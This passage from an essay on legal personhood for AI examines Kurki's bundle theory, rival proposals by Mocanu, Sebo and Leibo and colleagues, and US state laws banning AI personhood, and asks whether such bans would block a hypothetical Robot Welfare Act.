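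If legal persons could vote, anyone who copied AIs with that status could create voters, which would threaten democracy. Kurki's theory partly answers this concern, because voting is not on his list of the incidents of legal personhood, and he stressed in 2023 that legal persons need not all have equal rights. A legislature could protect AIs from cruelty without giving them any political rights.

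Copies of an AI complicate a simple ban on cruelty less than they complicate the other elements of legal personhood. If each running copy can suffer, each has a right under the interest theory, and the law can protect them all without identifying each one, as animal welfare law does with hens. Property and standing are harder, because a court has to know who owns the money and who is suing. Kurki calls the set of rights and duties held under one name a "legal platform", and he observes that companies create and dissolve such platforms at will. A legislature could settle who pays a debt by attaching a platform to a model or to every copy, but we still wouldn't know which of them suffers.

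The AI that looks after the manuscript has its claim-rights because of its job, so it hardly matters which copy does the work. For a sentient AI, how copies are counted could matter a great deal. If each copy were a separate being and ending its run counted as homicide, a company might break the law every time a conversation ended.

An AI's lack of a body raises a related difficulty, which Kurki addresses only in part. In 2023 he wrote that if an AI had a robotic body, the law could protect its physical integrity, while ownership, contracts and legal standing could protect its autonomy. He did not explain what bodily integrity would mean for a program running on a company's servers. Deleting the program, retraining it so that its preferences change, or shutting it down might count as violations. But shutdown may not resemble killing if the company has saved the program's state and can restart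 it the next day.

Cruelty to an AI is also hard to define. We know roughly what is bad for a dog because dogs have bodies and nervous systems much like ours. We don't know what is bad for an AI, and we wouldn't know just from learning that it was sentient. Even a humanoid robot might not mind losing an arm but suffer from something that no human would notice. If a legislature guessed wrong, it could pass a Robot Welfare Act that served none of the robots' interests and so gave them no rights, even though they were sentient.

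Kurki says much more about the last difference, which is that AI systems act. Unlike an infant, an AI might be able to sign contracts and go to court itself. Kurki's theory allows for this, because an AI of ultimate value could have active incidents as well as passive ones. It could also have a status between an infant's and an adult's, like that of an adolescent who, in some countries, can own property separate from her father's while he keeps some control over what she does with it. In 2023 Kurki added a similar scale for responsibility. The law could attribute everything an AI does to its owner, or hold the AI itself responsible in some or nearly all cases.

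However, the comparison with children leaves out a conflict of interest. A child's representative is usually a parent, whereas the obvious representative for an AI is the company that built it. That company also earns money from the AI's work and may be the most likely to violate its rights.

Holding an AI responsible can also conflict with protecting it. Kurki thinks punishing AIs can make sense as a deterrent, even if they have no self-interest, because an AI with goals would avoid whatever stopped it from achieving them. In 2019 he suggested disabling an AI that broke the law, and in 2023 he also mentioned forced labour, reprogramming and destruction. These proposals are reasonable for a system that feels nothing, but if the system were sentient, they would include some of the acts that passive personhood is supposed to protect it from. If shutdown counted as homicide, disabling the AI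 would amount to the death penalty.

Kurki also mentions that a legislature could make AIs purely onerous legal persons, answerable for what they do but without the protections of legal personhood, as slaves were in the United States. Punishing slaves protected owners and third parties from slaves' crimes, and he says that punishing robots would serve largely the same purpose. So if a legislature made AIs responsible only to fill gaps in liability, and later discovered that they were sentient, it would have given them a legal position much like a slave's.

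## Other proposals for AI, and laws that forbid AI personhood

Kurki's account of passive personhood holds that legal personhood is a divisible bundle and that a passive legal person must have ultimate value. Other writers on AI have usually adopted only one of these ideas. Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Whether those laws would also stop a state from protecting a sentient AI depends partly on how a court defines a legal person.

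### Proposals that use part of the theory

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", so that they could pay for damage they caused. By 2020 it saw no need for this. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) examined a status between full personhood and none. An earlier proposal for AI had borrowed this status, called *Teilrechtsfähigkeit* or partial legal capacity, from German civil law. An entity with partial legal capacity has only the rights and duties that particular rules give it. The concept dates from the 1930s, when it was used to deprive Jewish people of their rights. Courts later used it in cases about unborn children and companies that were still being formed.

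With partial capacity, lawmakers add rights and duties one at a time and justify each addition. If they made AI systems full legal persons, they would have to justify every right they withheld, such as workers' rights. Mocanu argues that partial capacity makes sense only if personhood is a cluster of separable elements, and that its use in Germany therefore supports Kurki. But she prefers "gradient" to "bundle". If no single incident turns a nonperson into a person, any threshold looks arbitrary, and she thinks a gradient better captures how different kinds of incident place an entity in different positions. However, a gradient has no clearer threshold than a bundle, so it doesn't help a court deciding whether an AI is a person.

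Mocanu adopts the bundle idea but makes little use of the passive part of the theory. She objects that appealing to ultimate value moves the question into ethics without explaining why that value should affect legal status. Her approach gives an AI the capacities it needs for its function, which would rarely include protection from pain. But the German rules on unborn children presumably serve the children's own interests, so a legislature could include passive rights in partial capacity.

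Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, is concerned with beings that may matter for their own sake. Sebo, in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (2025), argues that the law should treat many insects and some future AI systems as legal persons. The simplest version of the argument has three premises:

1. If we should give a being at least minimal moral consideration, we should give it at least minimal legal consideration.
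2. If we should give a being at least minimal legal consideration, we should treat it as a legal person.
3. We should give many insects and some future AI systems at least minimal moral consideration.

The third premise rests on an argument about risk. Drunk driving is wrong even if a particular trip has only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and Sebo thinks we should also take seriously a one in a thousand chance of harming a sentient being.

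Sebo finds this argument convincing but relies on a longer one, which compares four possible bases for legal personhood: species membership, social contracts, communities and capacities. The last three each have a strict version, which would exclude many humans, and a looser one. Using deliberately sceptical probabilities, he gives the species view a one in four chance of being right and each version of the other three a one in eight chance. He then assumes that insects and AI systems have a one in eight chance of being persons on each looser version and no chance on the other views. The total is 3 × 1/8 × 1/8, or about one in twenty, which is still far above one in a thousand.

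Sebo draws mainly on Kurki's description of the Orthodox View and does not use Kurki's bundle theory. His second premise assumes that the law recognises only persons and nonpersons. He leans towards keeping that division, but says that if the law adds a middle category, such as "quasi-persons", his argument supports putting these beings at least in that category. He cares most that the law protects them for their own sakes.

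Kurki's category of legal subjects already covers beings that the law protects without making them legal persons. On the Bundle Theory, Sebo's argument would therefore support something like the imaginary Robot Welfare Act. A legislature could protect robots from cruelty on slight evidence of sentience and wait for better evidence before granting them property or protection from shutdown. Sebo can reach a similar result, because he allows some legal persons to have fewer and weaker rights than others. The two approaches differ mostly in what they call the robots, but that matters a great deal in a state that forbids AI "personhood".

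*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) divides the bundle more freely than Kurki does. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that their position resembles his but put more emphasis on the bundle's "plasticity". They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then harms someone. Maritime law offers a model, since a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an AI's money or halt its software without deciding whether the AI was conscious. Kurki could accept most of this, since he doesn't require sentience for contracts or liability either.

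Kurki would disagree with Leibo and colleagues about rights that protect an AI. They describe a family that has spent decades talking to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. Her descendants might come to see the AI as an ancestor and think they have a duty to care for it. Their model is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 and which local Māori regard as an ancestor. On Kurki's theory, the family might have duties concerning the AI, but the AI could not hold passive rights for its own sake unless it was sentient.

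The opposite case, an AI that suffers while nobody cares, is more troubling for Leibo and colleagues. They hold that personhood depends on a community's recognition, so in their view the community has not overlooked a status that the AI already had. Kurki would agree that the AI has no legal rights until the law imposes duties towards it, but he can still say that it has ultimate value. Leibo and colleagues object that basing personhood on consciousness forces a choice between the full set of human rights and none. Kurki's theory requires sentience for purely passive personhood but does not force that choice.

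### The bans

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022. It provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted ..." (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) records that the governor signed that bill on March 31, 2022. It replaced House Bill 647, which LegiScan's *ID H0647* (2022) lists as dead. Liebman (2026) describes the replacement in his detailed history in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, but writes in his introduction that House Bill 647 became law.

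As drafted, the first bill denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to inanimate objects, which arguably include corporations. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, returned with a version that added the word "nonhuman" and preserved the status of existing kinds of legal entity. She told colleagues that a planned robot brothel in Texas had been about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, found no indication that anyone had proposed this.

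Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list, which includes weather and "an astronomical object". No governmental entity, including courts, agencies, local legislative bodies and the state legislature, may "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything on the list. Idaho's law doesn't define legal personhood, but Utah's defines it as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another kind of person under state law. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). A trial court dismissed the case that May because it considered the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide.

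North Dakota's law is weaker than those of these two states, though it is often listed with them. An early draft from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly would have denied AI personhood "or any right personhood entails". Legislators dropped that wording and instead amended the general definition of "person" in the state's code. Under *House Bill No. 1361*, the term "does not include" AI, animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment. Liebman points out that this definition governs how courts read the word in other statutes and doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood.

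Since 2025, more of the bills have focused on AI. Tennessee enacted one in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's (2025) summary, it excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in the state's code. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which include the appointment of robots as chief executives. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Oklahoma's House passed the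 bill by 94 votes to 2.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would do the same "for all purposes under State law" and would also prevent an AI from being anyone's spouse. Another Missouri House bill, *HB 2286*, nearly copies Utah's list and does not mention sentience.

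### What the bans forbid

Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah laws fit neither main theory of legal personhood. Both states already protect animals from cruelty for the animals' own sakes, so on the Orthodox View their animals would be legal persons, even though the laws declare that they are not.

Liebman considers three readings of the bans under the Bundle Theory. They might forbid nonhumans to have *any* incident of legal personhood, but both states already protect some animals from being killed without good reason, and Utah lets pets benefit from trusts. They might forbid nonhumans to have *all* the incidents, but that would give a court almost no guidance, because infants lack some of them and are still persons. Or they might forbid nonhumans to have enough incidents for personhood. Nobody knows how many that is, so Liebman calls the bans "hopelessly vague" on this reading. He blames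 the legislators for this more than he blames Kurki's theory.

The vagueness is limited, because a law can have an uncertain boundary and still have clear cases on either side. A dog under an ordinary welfare statute, for example, is clearly not a legal person on Kurki's theory. The third reading also fits some of what the legislators said. Utah senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person, and the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, agreed that the legislature could give lakes and streams more rights. Liebman cites these remarks as evidence of a clash with the Orthodox View. They come close to Kurki's distinction between legal subjects and legal persons, although Kurki would deny that a lake can hold a claim-right.

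The bans also leave corporate personhood unchanged. Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman discusses, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with corporate personhood when an AI runs a company, because the AI then makes decisions for a legal person. If Kurki is right that an AI in complete and irrevocable control of an ownerless company could itself be a legal person, an AI could gain much of what Idaho's law was meant to prevent by controlling such a company.

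### Would a ban block a Robot Welfare Act?

Liebman asks, without answering, whether a judge in one of these states could grant a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property. A Robot Welfare Act that forbade gratuitous cruelty to household robots would raise a simpler version of this question. No court has ruled on such an Act, so the answers in the table are inferences from the competing definitions and Idaho's wording. They assume that the robots can suffer and that the interest theory of rights is correct.

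| Account of legal personhood | The robots' status under the Act | Conflict with Idaho's ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodox View: rights or duties | Persons, because they hold a right | Yes |
| Orthodox View: rights and duties | Not persons, because they have no duties | No |
| Orthodox View: capacity for rights | Not persons, because the ban denies them the capacity for rights | No, but the Act would protect them without giving them rights |
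| Bundle Theory | Legal subjects with one weak right | No |

On the reading in the first row, if the robots felt nothing, the Act would give them no rights, so it would not make them persons and the ban would not apply. The ban would block the Act only if the robots could suffer, which is when they would need it. This is a good reason for a court to reject that reading. Under the Bundle Theory, Idaho could pass the Act, but the ban would probably conflict with a further law that freed the robots from ownership and treated shutting one down as homicide.

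Idaho's ban also appears in a chapter of the state's code called "Parties to Actions", which suggests that its main purpose is to keep nonhumans from suing. A prosecutor could enforce the Robot Welfare Act without making a robot a party to the case.

Utah is harder because its definition mentions rights. If "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" means any one of them, a right against cruelty might be enough for personhood, even if it is not enough on Kurki's theory. But the ban lists animals alongside AI, and it does not purport to repeal Utah's animal cruelty laws. A court that let those laws stand would struggle to explain why a similar law for robots could not. It could read the definition as covering a person's whole legal position, or treat the Act as imposing duties on people without giving robots any rights.

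North Dakota and Tennessee pose less of a problem, since a law that protects "robots" does not depend on the definition of "person". North Dakota's abandoned draft would have been a bigger problem, because someone could argue that protection from cruelty is a right that personhood entails.

A declaration that AI is not sentient could hinder the protection of robots more than a ban on AI personhood would. If the Robot Welfare Act made it a crime to cause a robot to suffer, a prosecutor in a state with Missouri's proposed law would have to prove that a robot had suffered, even though the state had declared that AI is not sentient. Legislators could avoid this problem by banning specific acts, such as burning a robot for fun, or by amending the declaration. A state legislature can usually change its own earlier statutes, so none of these laws could permanently stop it from protecting robots,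 but courts, agencies and city councils do not have that power.

### Objections to any AI personhood

Joanna Bryson objected to legal personhood for machines well before her 2026 paper. In an article with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, which Liebman cites, she argued that powerful people could exploit it. For instance, a company might let an AI take the blame for harm and so protect its own money. That would require the AI to be liable for what it does, and perhaps to own property, but a ban on cruelty to the AI would not make it liable or let it own anything.

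Mocanu reports that Bryson and her co-authors also hold that a human legal system exists mainly to give human interests priority over those of nonhumans. Such a system could still include a welfare law, because animal welfare statutes let human purposes outweigh an animal's pain, and people can support them without thinking a dog is a human's peer.

Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale raise an objection that does apply to the Robot Welfare Act. In a 2024 article that Liebman quotes, they call the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen" that draws attention away from surveillance, environmental damage and injustice to people. Even a weak right for robots could have that effect. The objection is strong while there is little reason to think robots feel anything, but it would be much weaker if they did, because their suffering would then be one of the harms at stake. The philosopher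 Thomas Metzinger would avoid the problem by halting research that could produce sentient AI. His proposal is compatible with a welfare law, which might still be needed if someone ignored the moratorium.

### Kurki's recent work

Kurki has become more interested in agency. In 2025 he and Paulina Siemieniec, who writes about animals and legal personhood, published an article questioning the assumption that animals are passive. If that assumption is wrong, an infant is an imperfect model for a dog as well as for an AI. Kurki also has a European Research Council project on legal agency, whose work on AI concerns responsibility and representation. Representation would matter even for a sentient robot with only one right, because someone independent of its manufacturer would have to be able to complain when the manufacturer violated that right.
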